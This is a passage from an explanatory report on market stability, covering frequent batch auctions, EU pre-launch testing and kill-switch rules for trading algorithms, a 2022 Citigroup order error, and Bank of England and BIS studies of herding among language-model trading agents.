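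Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill used 2015 records from the London Stock Exchange to estimate the potential benefit of such a change, which London did not introduce. Races to trade first accounted for about a fifth of trading in the largest British shares, and eliminating them would have cut the cost of liquidity by about 17%. In a laboratory experiment by Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas, batch auctions led participants to spend less on speed than they did under continuous trading, and trading costs were lower and more stable.

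Exchanges have not moved steadily towards batch auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange ran them throughout the trading day, eventually every five seconds, until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. In Europe, the exchange operator Cboe runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second alongside its continuous market, and traders can choose between them.

Batch auctions might make market makers less likely to withdraw, because they would no longer risk losing a speed race after every piece of news. Batch auctions would help less when many traders react the same way. If 90% of the market wants to sell after a fall, collecting the orders into batches still leaves too few buyers.

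### Testing algorithms before use

The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, apply to the programs themselves. Before a firm uses a new trading algorithm or substantially changes an old one, it must test that the algorithm

- does not behave in unintended ways,
- does not contribute to disorderly trading,
- keeps working in stressed markets, and can be switched off if necessary.

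The firm must run these tests away from the live market, then launch the algorithm with limits on things such as order size. Every year it must review its systems and check that they can handle twice the heaviest traffic of the past six months. It also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders. Exchanges must require members to certify that they have tested their algorithms, and must offer a simulated market that can imitate disorderly conditions.

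These tests can catch a program that floods the market with orders by mistake, but they are less suited to problems that arise from interactions between programs. Suppose the similar agents in the earlier example belong to 90 firms, each with 1% of the market. A firm testing its agent alone would find that, after a 1% fall, the agent pushes the price down by only another 0.012%, which looks harmless. Together, the 90 agents push it down by another 1.08%. A test would reveal this only if it included the other firms' agents or realistic copies of them.

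Nobody has a good measure of how many disruptions the rules have prevented. The rules took effect across the EU at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group, and severe crashes are rare. One British case shows both the value and the limits of automatic controls. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and European share prices briefly fell. Britain had kept the EU's rules after leaving, and its regulators fined the bank about £62 million. The case is better evidence about order limits than about pre-launch testing, because the algorithm was carrying out a human's mistaken instruction.

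### What supervisors had adopted by late 2026

Until 2026, the Bank of England maintained that existing rules were sufficient for AI. Seers (2026) describes Breeden's June speech as a departure from that view. In October 2025, Hall had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By September 2026, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

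| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Circuit breakers based on price falls | in force on American and many other exchanges |
| Testing and kill switches for each firm's algorithms | in force in the EU and Britain |
| Frequent batch auctions for whole markets | proposed by economists; some exchanges offer similar auctions as an option |
| International practices for adopting AI | guidance from the Financial Stability Board |
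| Market-wide guardrails for AI trading | under study at the Bank of England |
| Public policy goals in agents' objectives | under study at the Bank of England |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators internationally, consulted in June on its practices for matters such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB "strongly" encouraged firms' boards to consider safeguards, which is weaker than requiring them.

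The Bank of England is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, to build a simulated market in which language-model agents manage investments (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The researchers plan to compare the agents with simpler rule-based programs, find out what makes the agents behave similarly, and test ways to influence their behaviour. Unlike a firm testing its algorithm alone, they can observe how agents affect one another. The results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble those firms eventually use.

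Breeden said that this work could also explore whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals. In the example, if each agent had to count part of the harm its selling does to the market, it would sell less after a fall. Reducing the agents' reaction from 1.2 to 1.0 would make each fall smaller than the last even when they form 90% of the market, though a 1% shock would still grow to a total fall of 10%. But an owner could profit by removing the new objective and selling before everyone else, so supervisors would need a way to check that it was still there.
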